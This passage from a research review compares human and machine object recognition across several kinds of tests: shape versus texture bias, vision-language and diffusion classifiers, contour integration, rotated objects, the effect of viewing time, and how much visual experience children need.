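Training on the restyled pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the original preference for texture must have come largely from the ImageNet data, where texture was a shortcut to the correct label.

The effect on robustness was mixed. The retrained network beat the ordinary one on almost all of the laboratory's own distortions, including several kinds of noise, but did worse on blur. On ImageNet-C, its average error score was 77.3, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network (lower is better). It did better on noise but worse on blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both collections together lowered the ImageNet-C score to 69.3 and kept accuracy on ordinary photographs at 74.6%.

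Geirhos and colleagues credited the gains to shape, which noise and weather disturb less than texture. But restyling also exposes a network to many kinds of altered pictures, which might improve robustness on its own. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) separated the two explanations by training networks on edge maps, line drawings computed from photographs. This increased shape bias but did not consistently improve robustness. The higher shape bias of networks trained on restyled pictures may therefore be mostly a by-product of the varied training that made them robust.

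### Problems with the measure

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give this example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When they reduced the numerical precision of trained networks step by step, accuracy fell but measured shape bias rose.

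Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. Suppose a network's first choice among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". If the test permits only a few classes and "rabbit" is not among them, the test records "cat" as its answer. Kim and colleagues averaged results over many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks. With all classes permitted, 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture, which would give a shape bias of 16%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%, which would give a shape bias of 40%.

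Style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly, and it can make one of them almost invisible. In a study with 88 participants, people agreed fairly well about the shapes in the original test (0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the textures (0.29). People may therefore have favoured shape partly because they could not name the textures, which might also explain why they found it so hard to ignore shape when asked to. Geirhos and colleagues had also tested images made by cutting textures to the outline of an object. People still favoured shape with these images, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

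Kim and colleagues built a replacement that presents shape and texture in separate pictures and scores a model by how highly it ranks the right label among all its classes. On this test, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has almost no preference (0.49 for texture, where 0.5 is neutral), whereas the original test gives 0.77. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, showed a clear shape preference on the new test but not on the old one. The new test also has a weakness, because its shape pictures and texture pictures show different objects, such as clocks and hourglasses for shape and strawberries and coral for texture. It therefore measures how well a model uses each cue alone, not which cue the model follows when the two conflict.

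*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that even a perfect conflict test would not show how much a model depends on texture when shape and texture agree. A network can also encode shape in its intermediate layers and still answer by texture. Some researchers now word their claims accordingly. For example, *The Shape of Events* (2026) introduced a training method that brought a model's choices close to people's on cue-conflict images, but described the result as a shift in preference, not as strictly less reliance on texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that the balance between shape and texture answers also varied greatly between object classes, which averages hide.

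### Vision-language models

Training with language tends to move models towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found this shift in small image classifiers trained with language guidance. For full vision-language models, the main evidence comes from *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024), which tested a wide range of models from 2024 or earlier on the original cue-conflict images. When the models chose from a list of classes, most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, well above ResNet-50's 22% but well below people's 96%.

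Many of these models used a version of CLIP to process images. CLIP alone had a shape bias of about 60%, and most of the full models scored higher. The image-processing part passed on information about both shape and texture, but the language part tended to suppress one of them. Changing the wording of the prompt could therefore lower shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72%, without much effect on accuracy. It was often easier to move a model towards texture than towards shape.

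In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models, from families including Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, on seven kinds of mixed image and collected ten human answers for each image. One kind combines a blurred version of one object with the fine detail of another. It is related to the conflict between shape and texture, because blur preserves overall form and removes most surface detail. People's answers matched the blurred object 79.5% of the time, compared with between 42% and 60% for the four models reported in detail.

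Instructions could overcome some preferences but not this one. Those four models went by the words printed over an object more than 98% of the time when prompted to, but prompting them to go by the blurred object raised their scores only to between 56% and 68%. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations showed that several of the cues that resisted prompting were only weakly present in the visual information that reached the language part, so a better prompt could not make the models use them.

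### Image generators as classifiers

The first models to match people's shape bias were built to produce pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) describes how three text-to-image models were turned into classifiers by finding the class label that best accounts for a given picture. If all classes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule implies that the most probable class y for a picture x is the one with the highest p(x | y), the probability of the picture given the class. An ordinary classifier instead learns to predict the class directly from the picture.

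Two of the generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Their reconstruction errors give an estimate of how well each label fits:

1. Add random noise to the test picture.
2. For each class, let the model reconstruct the picture from the noisy version, guided by a text such as "A bad photo of a dog".
3. Measure the squared difference between each reconstruction and the original.
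4. Repeat this with different amounts of noise and take a weighted average for each class.
5. Choose the class with the smallest average error.

The third generator, Parti, builds a picture piece by piece and gives p(x | y) directly, with one pass for each class.

The table compares these generators with ordinary classifiers. Accuracy and error consistency are averages over the 17 datasets in the 2021 comparison of people and models. People's average shape bias was 96%, and individuals ranged from 92% to 99%.

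| Model | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
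| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

Imagen and Stable Diffusion came close to human accuracy overall without being trained as classifiers. Imagen's errors were more like people's than those of any earlier model, but people still agreed with one another considerably more. All three generators did much worse than people on rotated pictures. They also had trouble drawing rotated objects, which suggests that the weakness lies in the models and not only in the method used to get classifications from them.

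The same table shows that shape bias and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Using 80 descriptions of each class instead of one, without changing the network, lowered CLIP's shape bias by 23 points and raised its accuracy by 16.

Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion models favour shape because noise hides fine texture before it hides overall form. They tested this by adding the same type of noise to ResNet-50's training pictures, which raised its shape bias from 21% to 57% but its accuracy by only one point. Adding noise to the test pictures as well raised shape bias to 78%, while accuracy fell to 43%. Noise can evidently make a network favour shape by removing texture, without making it better at recognising objects. Low resolution may have had a similar effect on Imagen, which received pictures only 64 pixels wide, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion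 used pictures 512 pixels wide and still had a shape bias of 93%.

### From shape to concept

Even if people and a model both recognise cats by shape, the model may not have learned the same concept. It can follow shape when shape and texture conflict and still rely on a different correlate, such as scenery. The cue-conflict test could not reveal whether a model relies on scenery, because the objects in its images came from photographs with plain white backgrounds.

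A conflicting background texture can mislead diffusion classifiers. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2 on photographs from 20 classes. When the backgrounds were given a conflicting texture, its accuracy fell from 91% to 72%, while that of an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder fell from 98% to 90%. Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy to 81% but hardly affected OpenCLIP's. The diffusion classifier adds up reconstruction error over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object. An earlier version of Stable Diffusion had reached 93% shape bias, so a model with a human-like preference for shape over texture may still rely heavily on the background.

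A model that relies on shape might still follow local pieces of outline, such as a pointed ear, and take little account of how they fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it recognises both pictures, so random guessing among the nine classes would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs.

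On the anagram test, the scores of 86 models ranged from almost nothing to near the human level. Training on restyled pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on anagram scores. Two vision transformers of the same size, with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (75% and 76%), scored 78% and 24%. The higher-scoring one, a SigLIP model, was trained on images paired with text, and the other on images with class labels. The anagram score also correlated more strongly than shape bias did with robustness to noise (0.81 compared with 0.62) and with reliance on the object instead of the background (0.76 compared with 0.32).

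A model could pass the anagram test without having the concept of a wolf. Shape is itself a correlate for many classes, though usually a more dependable one than texture or scenery. A cushion can have a cat's outline, and a cat curled up in a basket may have an outline like a loaf of bread. Texture can also be a good cue, as it is for strawberries. When Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50, the more accurate ones tended to be better at using both shape and texture. A person's answer to a picture of an elephant-skinned cat shows which cue the person trusts more when the pictured thing doesn't exist, but it is weaker evidence about how the person decides what counts as a cat.

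### Objects in fragments

The anagrams keep all of an object's parts and test whether a model uses their arrangement. A harder test removes most of the parts. People can often recognise a saucepan from a few disconnected pieces of its outline because the visual system joins them into a continuous line, a process called contour integration.

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 people and 1,038 models on recognition of objects with broken outlines. The researchers took photographs of 48 everyday objects, four from each of 12 categories, and replaced each object's outline with small separate marks. The 100% level had as many marks as would fit along the outline without overlapping, and eight sparser levels went down to 12% of that number. Half of the participants saw short line segments that pointed along the outline. The other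 half saw round dots, which mark a position but no direction. Everyone also saw the complete outlines and the original colour photographs. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

Participants saw the pictures in order from sparsest to densest, so they might have improved simply by practising or by seeing the same objects again. The team tested ten more participants to check for this.

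The researchers tested the models in two ways. For some, they used the existing ImageNet labels, matched to the 12 categories. They also gave every model a new final layer, trained on 120 fragmented pictures of other objects, to find out whether its internal features contained the necessary information. Most models, like people, did very well on complete outlines and photographs. Differences appeared when the outlines were broken up. The table gives approximate accuracy calculated from the researchers' fitted curves, with segments and dots combined.

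| Marks remaining | People | Models with existing labels | Models with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

On average, people and the retrained models started at about the same level, but people improved far more with each additional mark. The best models did much better than the average model. GPT-4o came close to people without any extra training.

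People were much more accurate with segments than with dots. Contour integration predicts this, because a segment's direction shows which marks belong to the same line. Models were also more accurate with segments, though on average by a smaller margin. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference in accuracy "integration bias", so a model that recognises 60% of the segment pictures and 50% of the dot pictures has an integration bias of 10 percentage points. Models with a larger integration bias did better on the task as a whole and, in a subset of 50 models, were also more accurate on ImageNet-C.

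The team concludes that contour integration underlies human-like recognition. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they may appear, because a model that is guessing on both kinds of picture will have no integration bias, regardless of its methods. A larger bias becomes possible as accuracy rises above chance. Larger training sets could also improve both integration and general robustness without one causing the other.

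A training experiment gives more direct evidence of a link between integration and shape bias. Small networks trained on ImageNet and fragmented versions of its pictures had a stronger shape bias on the cue-conflict images than a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, even though they had never trained on conflicting textures. The reverse effect was weaker, since the Stylized-ImageNet network had barely half the integration bias of people. Training on fragments also made the networks slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour photographs.

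### Learned or built in

Neuroscientists have traditionally linked contour integration to sideways connections in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. These connections join cells that respond to lines in different places. Some researchers had concluded that artificial neural networks need similar connections, and a 2018 study found that ordinary convolutional networks, which lack them, struggled to learn an abstract line-tracing task.

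The results of Lonnqvist and colleagues point to scale instead. The number of images in a model's training set correlated strongly with its accuracy on fragments (0.81). Computation per image mattered less, and architecture mattered little on average. Integration bias also increased with training set size. But models began to approach human accuracy only at about five billion training images, and with the new final layer. The test pictures were unpublished, but as with other web-scale models, some training images, such as dotted drawings, may have resembled them.

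These models show that a system can acquire the behaviour without copying the brain's sideways connections, but not that it can do so without any built-in structure. Vision transformers are designed with a mechanism called attention, which lets each patch of a picture draw on information from every other patch. Training determines how the model uses these connections. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2, a transformer that did well on the anagrams. Its score dropped sharply when they limited patches in the middle layers to their nearest neighbours, but changed little when they blocked the neighbours and left the distant patches.

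The content of the training pictures may matter as well as their number. Lonnqvist and colleagues point out that photographers usually choose clear views, so internet pictures contain relatively few objects partly hidden behind others. People see such objects constantly and have to connect the visible pieces. A model trained on pictures with more partly hidden objects might learn contour integration from fewer images, but the experiment did not test this.

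## Objects in unusual poses and the effect of viewing time

Turning an object changes its whole outline and can hide the parts that identify it, such as the face of a watch, whereas blur, borrowed textures and broken outlines usually leave it the right way up. People recognise turned objects very well if they have time to look, while most vision networks have done poorly. Some researchers have concluded that models need more processing time too, though several recent models perform well without it.

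### Overturned buses and household objects

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, on pictures rendered from detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire engine. The network correctly labelled 83% of the pictures rendered from common angles. When the team placed and rotated each object at random, the network's accuracy for the median object was only 3%. Turning an object 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly labelled pose was typically enough to cause an error.

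The 3% figure overstates the effect of rotation, because random placement also changed the object's distance, and most of the correct answers were for objects close to the camera. The team also didn't measure people's accuracy on the same pictures. Their training experiment is more informative. They retrained AlexNet, an older network, on poses that had caused errors. Its error rate on random poses of the training objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but it was still 89% on seven other objects from the same classes. Training on one type of noise had similarly failed to help with other types.

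In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) studied the problem with real photographs. They paid almost 6,000 people to photograph objects at home. An app showed each person which room to use and an animated box turning into the required position, then overlaid the box on the camera view so the person could line up the object with it. The photographs covered 50 object rotations and three camera angles. After checks, 50,000 photographs remained, showing 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

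Six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on those 113 classes than on ImageNet's photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152 classified 29% of images correctly. Its accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations for a class, and by about 15 points between camera angles and between rooms. Seven people scored about 95% in a preliminary test.

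Most of that gap has since closed. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.2% on the shared classes for a model trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and 22 million videos, and 88.0% for SigLIP 2, which was trained to match images with text. The remaining difference of about seven points is only a rough comparison, because the 95% for people came from asking them which objects were present in a scene.

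### Fifty-one rotated objects

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared people and machine learning models on the same rotated objects. They chose 3D models of 51 objects from ImageNet classes, each with a clear upright position and a shape that looks different from different angles. They rendered every object upright and in 180 random rotations, without a background.

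The team selected 147 test pictures using Noisy Student, the network that had outperformed people on distorted photographs in 2021. For each object, they took the upright view, a rotated view that Noisy Student labelled correctly and, where there was one, a rotated view that it mislabelled. They paired each picture with two names, the right one and a wrong one that Noisy Student had ranked highly, so guessing would be right half the time.

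Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Everyone then saw flickering coloured squares for half a second, after which the two names appeared and people could take as long as they liked to choose. Afterwards they saw the same pictures again with no time limit and answered in about two seconds on average. The team gave the same choices to five vision networks and seven vision-language models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows accuracy in percent.

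| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
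| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

Claude 3 Opus could score below 50% because the team counted any answer other than the two names as wrong.

When the team turned the objects only 10 degrees from upright, the five networks scored between 91% and 100%, so the artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the networks' failures. Alcorn and colleagues caused errors with similarly small turns, but they started from random poses, many of them already unusual.

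The choice of pictures puts the networks at a disadvantage. Noisy Student fails on about 14.5% of random poses, but nearly half of the rotated pictures in the test were ones it had failed on. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses Noisy Student had labelled correctly and 54.2% on the others. If the test had contained the two kinds in the same proportions as random poses, the average would have been roughly 76% instead of 67%. People with no time limit were almost perfect on both kinds, so they would still have been far ahead.

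### Forty milliseconds

When people saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the five networks but made different mistakes. People's accuracy was about the same whether or not Noisy Student had failed on a pose, while the networks' accuracy was 26 points lower on the poses it had failed on. Error consistency was also significantly higher between networks than between networks and people.

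Some of the errors suggest why. Most people chose the right label for a rotated stretcher, but the networks labelled it "matchstick", perhaps because its thin legs look like matches. All five networks correctly labelled a jellyfish seen from an odd angle, but most people chose "lampshade", which fits its overall shape and colour. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people rely more on an object's structure, even in a brief glimpse, and that networks rely more on its details. This fits the earlier results on texture, but the team chose these examples after seeing the errors and did not vary structure and detail separately.

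The agreement between networks is probably somewhat inflated. Half of the test consisted of poses that one network had failed on, and if networks tend to fail on the same poses, such a test will show more agreement than random poses would. Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, found the same pattern with 176 systematically rotated objects. Networks agreed strongly with one another, people agreed moderately with one another, and people and networks agreed least. The 15 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and still outperformed the networks. People and networks both did worst on objects seen from above or below.

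Viewing time therefore affects whether people or models do better. Ollikka and colleagues note that brief exposures may have lowered people's scores in the 2021 comparison on distorted photographs too. But the best models also outscored people on LAION-C, where people had longer to look.

### What people do with the extra time

The five networks process a picture in one pass through a fixed series of layers, so a longer exposure would not change their answers. People's accuracy rose by 29 points on rotated objects and 8 points on upright ones when viewing time increased from 40 milliseconds to unlimited. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that recognising an unusual pose takes further mental processing, which the mask interrupts.

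Several processes might explain why people recognize objects in unusual poses better when they see them for longer. The brain might be gathering more evidence, since fine and coarse details reach the visual cortex at different times and a longer look averages out noise. Later visual areas might send signals back to earlier ones, which earlier research suggests begins about 80 milliseconds after a picture appears. People might also move their eyes across the object or use brain regions outside the visual system. Eye movements and these other regions come into play too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, but they could contribute to the rest of the improvement.

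Older experiments support the idea that the extra work depends on the angle. In 1985 Pierre Jolicoeur found that people took longer to name drawings of everyday objects the further the drawings were turned from upright. This may be because people mentally rotate the object back, or because unfamiliar views supply weaker evidence and so take longer to judge.

Unlike the brief conditions, the one with no time limit had no mask, used pictures people had already seen once, and showed both names from the start. Someone unsure about the stretcher could look at it again with "stretcher" and "matchstick" in mind. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds avoids these problems, and accuracy on rotated objects still rose by 19 points, although the comparison was between two different groups of 12 people. This is good evidence that time matters, but the improvement could come from further processing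 or from a better look at the picture.

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured how viewing time affects people's recognition of objects in ordinary photographs. They collected 200,382 answers to 4,771 pictures from ImageNet and ObjectNet, showing each picture for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and offering 50 possible answers. A picture's minimum viewing time was the shortest exposure at which most people recognised the object. Pictures that needed longer tended to have atypical objects, poor lighting or partly hidden parts. In the laboratory, people recognised even these almost perfectly when they had 10 seconds.

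Most models did much worse on the pictures that people needed longer to recognise. For harder pictures, a ResNet-50 also reached its final prediction in later layers. ObjectNet was harder than ImageNet for models but not for people, and the difference was largest on the pictures that people were slow to recognise. CLIP came closest to the human pattern, even though it also processes a picture in a single pass.

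### Single-pass models that cope with rotation

Gemini's results are a problem for the view that models need extra processing time to recognise rotated objects. The vision-language models were told to answer in one or two words, which left no room for written reasoning, yet both Gemini models were within about two points of people with unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model may benefit from receiving the two names along with the picture, as people do. They also say Gemini may have been trained on more rotated objects, or even on these 3D models, which were available online. Google has published too little about the training data to settle this.

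SigLIP is easier to interpret because it processes the picture only once. It converts the picture and each name into lists of numbers and picks the name that matches better. It scored 14 points higher than SWAG on rotated objects. The number of training images can't fully explain the gap, since SWAG had trained on 3.6 billion. Al-Tahan and colleagues likewise found that the type of training accounted for about 20% of the variation between networks and the number of images for about 15%, while the choice between convolutional networks and transformers made little difference.

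Training on several views of the same scene may be especially useful. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a transformer trained to work out depth and camera position from such views. Each trial had two pictures of one object from different angles and one picture of another object, and the task was to find the odd one out. The objects included everyday things and invented shapes. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 without any training on the task, and people scored 78.9, which is not a significant difference. DINOv2, the image model that supplies VGGT's input, scored 28.5.

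The model's layers seemed to play a role similar to time for people. For each trial, Bonnen and colleagues found the layer at which VGGT's answer became correct and stayed correct. People took about 3.2 seconds to answer the trials that VGGT solved in its earliest layers and about 4.2 seconds for those it solved in its latest. The correlation was 0.80, but this was between averages over groups of trials, which hide most of the variation. They also caution that both measures may simply reflect how hard a trial is. Still, VGGT shows that a network can match objects across viewpoints at a human level in one pass if it has enough layers and suitable training. Naming a rotated object is a different task because the other view has to come from memory.

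### More computation when the model is used

A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can spend longer on a difficult picture. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) found that the time such a model spent on a photograph correlated with how long people took to label it, though only weakly (0.15) among the 60% of photographs that people labelled fastest. The human times also included finding the right label and moving a mouse to it. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a network that rotates one of two block shapes in steps until it can compare them. The network reproduced people's sequences of actions and partly explained their reaction times, but it could not directly explain why people take longer at 180 degrees than at 120. Neither study shows that recurrence makes a model better at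 naming rotated objects.

*AdaLoop* (Han, Lu et al., 2026) measured the benefit of repetition more directly by adding it to three existing vision-language models. The image-processing part of such a model normally runs once, before the model uses the question. AdaLoop sends the picture through some of that part's layers up to three times and uses the question to adjust what those layers do. The team trained the models on 600,000 examples of six kinds of visual puzzle, including counting, tracing paths and solving mazes.

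Extra passes raised accuracy by 2.8 to 4.6 points on new puzzles similar to those in training, and by 1.5 to 3.9 points on puzzles that were harder or drawn differently. Adjusting a single pass to the question had already raised accuracy more, by 7 to 10 points on the similar puzzles and 5 to 9 points on the changed ones. Even with both additions, the best of the three models scored only 43.9% on the changed puzzles, compared with 75.2% on the similar ones.

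Models that write out long chains of reasoning also use more computation to answer. Han and colleagues tested several such models on the same puzzles at their highest reasoning settings, without training them on the puzzles. Gemini 4 scored 86.1% on the familiar kind and 74.7% on the changed kind, while GPT-6 Astra scored 82.2% and 71.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62.8% and 40.0%, although it wrote about ten times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Across these models, more reasoning did not go with better answers. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require testing the same model on the same pictures with different amounts of reasoning, and the pictures would have to show rotated objects for the test to apply to unusual poses.

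Recent tests with rotated objects mostly measure how well models judge orientation, rather than whether they recognize the object. In Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues' *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2025), the best of 26 vision-language models scored 64.2% on coarse questions about orientation and 42.9% on fine ones. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many models could read the text in both an upright picture and a rotated copy, but almost always failed to predict the rotated text from the upright picture. These models can evidently read rotated text without being able to work out the effect of the rotation, so they may not be using the kind of mental rotation that people are thought to use.

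Some of the difficulty arises after a model has processed the picture. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), 12 models usually detected that an object had been rotated (87.8% on average) but often misjudged the angle. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations estimated the rough angle much better than the models' own answers did. Giving a model the rotation information recovered from its activations improved its answers.

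## How much experience robust recognition needs

The vision models that came closest to people on distorted, fragmented and rotated pictures had mostly learned from many millions of images. People might be robust for the same reason, since adults have spent years looking at things through rain, in poor light and from odd angles. If so, young children should be much less robust than adults and improve steadily as they see more.

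### Children and distorted photographs

Lukas Huber, Robert Geirhos and Felix Wichmann tested this prediction in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2023). They adapted the experiment with distorted photographs for 146 children aged 4 to 15 and also tested nine adults. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and participants pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet. One group saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise; another saw eidolon distortions, which scramble a picture locally; and a third sorted images with conflicting shape and texture.

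The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the two distortions. The "distorted" column covers the two strongest of the three distortion levels. The last column gives the team's preferred estimates for people and the training set size for networks.

| Observer | Undistorted | Distorted | Images seen (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 74 | 43 | 11–85 |
| Ages 7–9 | 91 | 56 | 17–135 |
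| Ages 10–12 | 93 | 57 | 24–190 |
| Ages 13–15 | 95 | 64 | 32–259 |
| Adults | 97 | 67 | 84–675 |
| VGG-19 | 97 | 13 | 1.3 |
| ResNeXt | 99 | 28 | 1.3 |
| BiT-M | 99 | 51 | 14 |
| SWSL | 100 | 49 | 940 |
| SWAG | 100 | 66 | 3,600 |

The youngest children clearly beat the two networks trained only on ImageNet, although they did much worse on undistorted pictures. Much of their difficulty came from particular classes. They recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but recognised aeroplanes nearly as well as adults did.

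Huber and colleagues therefore also measured how much of their original accuracy people kept as the pictures got worse, and concluded that robustness is essentially in place by age five. Their data support this conclusion better for moderate noise than for the hardest pictures. When noise replaced 20% of the pixels, the youngest children kept 82% of their accuracy and adults kept 75%. At 35% noise, the children kept 43% and adults 55%, and on the strongest eidolon distortion the children kept 38% and adults 55%. The samples were small, with only three adults for each distortion.

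Children also seemed to recognise objects in much the same way as adults. Their shape bias was already 88% at ages four to six, compared with 97% for adults and between 8% and 57% for the networks. On noisy pictures, error consistency averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and networks.

### Estimating what a child has seen

To compare children's experience with a network's training set, the team estimated how many fixations, or moments when the eyes rest on one place, a child has made by age five. An average five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds. In an earlier study, children of that age made about 2.56 fixations a second while looking at pictures, which gives a total of about 254 million.

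Many fixations show almost the same scene as the one before, so the team treated this total as a maximum. For its preferred range, it counted between every 24th and every third fixation as a new image, which gives 10.6 to 84.8 million images. For its minimum, it counted every 60th, which gives 4.2 million. The paper describes the minimum as one image a minute, but 60 fixations take only about 23 seconds at the assumed rate. One image a minute would give about 1.7 million.

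A network's experience can also be counted in more than one way, as distinct images or as total views. ResNeXt trained on 1.3 million photographs 90 times, for 115 million views. That is more than the preferred estimate for a five-year-old, yet ResNeXt was 15 points less accurate than five-year-olds on distorted pictures. SWAG did about as well as teenagers, but only after 7.2 billion views, roughly nine times the maximum estimate for a teenager.

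The comparison with BiT-M is less clear. Its 14 million training images fall between the low estimates for the two youngest groups, and its accuracy falls between those groups' accuracies. It looks much less efficient if one counts its 420 million image views instead. There is therefore good evidence that children need less data than most of these networks, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on what counts as an image.

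Experience may still matter, since between the ages of about 8 and 28, the estimated number of fixations grows fivefold and accuracy on distorted pictures rises by 11 points. But older participants may also concentrate better or know the classes better, so the improvement may not come from seeing more images.

### Brief glimpses at ages three to five

In *Fast and robust visual recognition young children* (2024), Ayzenberg and Lourenco tested 128 young children on object outlines that were complete, disrupted or missing pieces. Each outline appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a mask before and after it, and children chose between two answers. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance with every kind of outline at every speed. Three-year-olds did better than chance at every speed with complete outlines, but at only one speed with each of the other two kinds.

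The team gave networks up to 300 labelled photographs of each object and used the best result from several ways of training the final classifier. Even so, the networks rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds. The 2025 journal version, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, reports that models matched children only after receiving more examples of objects than a child could experience. Ayzenberg concluded that human vision is "far more data efficient than current AI" (Temple University, 2025).

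Some kinds of recognition develop later. A two-tone image is a photograph reduced to black and white patches. Adults can often interpret it once they have seen the original. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* found that four- and five-year-olds still made large errors on such images when shapes had unclear boundaries. When asked to find a hat, many picked a hat-like outline in the wrong place. Recognising an outline in a tenth of a second evidently doesn't require all the abilities adults use to interpret an unfamiliar picture.

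### Learning from a child's point of view

Estimates of how many images children see don't account for what those images contain. A child sees a few rooms, toys and people again and again, while ImageNet's photographs are much more varied. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks on recordings from head cameras worn by three children. The children were recorded for one or two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 31 months, for a total of 472 hours, including 194 from a child called S.

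The networks learned without labels. For example, one method trained a network to represent altered views of the same frame similarly. The researchers then froze the networks and tested their features on nine tasks, adding at most one layer trained on labelled examples. The tasks included recognising objects and places, marking where objects were, and classifying ordinary and distorted ImageNet pictures.

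Models trained on one child's recordings scored, on average, 65% to 70% as high as the same kind of model trained on all of ImageNet, while an untrained network reached 19%. The child-trained models also grouped many ImageNet classes into broad categories such as dogs, birds, vehicles and food, even though their training frames had no labels. The three children's recordings gave similar results, so these abilities didn't depend on one unusual home.

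The models generalised less well to new backgrounds. One task used 50 objects filmed against 11 backgrounds, six for training the final layer and five for testing. In this task and in maps of the models' attention, the child-trained models relied more on the background than the ImageNet model did. Models trained on small parts of ImageNet were also less focused on objects, which suggests that a learner needs to see objects against many backgrounds to learn to ignore the background.

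These results bear on the old dispute over how much of vision is inborn. Orhan and Lake mostly used vision transformers, which have few built-in assumptions about images and none specifically about objects. They argue that learning broad categories may therefore not require an innate ability to separate objects from their surroundings or an innate tendency to group things by kind. But their training method did include assumptions. For example, it treated cropped or recoloured versions of a frame as equivalent, which teaches a network that those changes usually don't matter.

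The models also performed much worse than a child. One explanation is that 472 hours, only about 40 days of waking life, was too little experience. Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic amount would be about a hundred times larger, and they leave open whether that would be enough. Huber and colleagues cite a less hopeful estimate from 2021 that such models would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match people. Because that extrapolation is so long, it is better evidence about the learning methods of the time than about what experience can teach.

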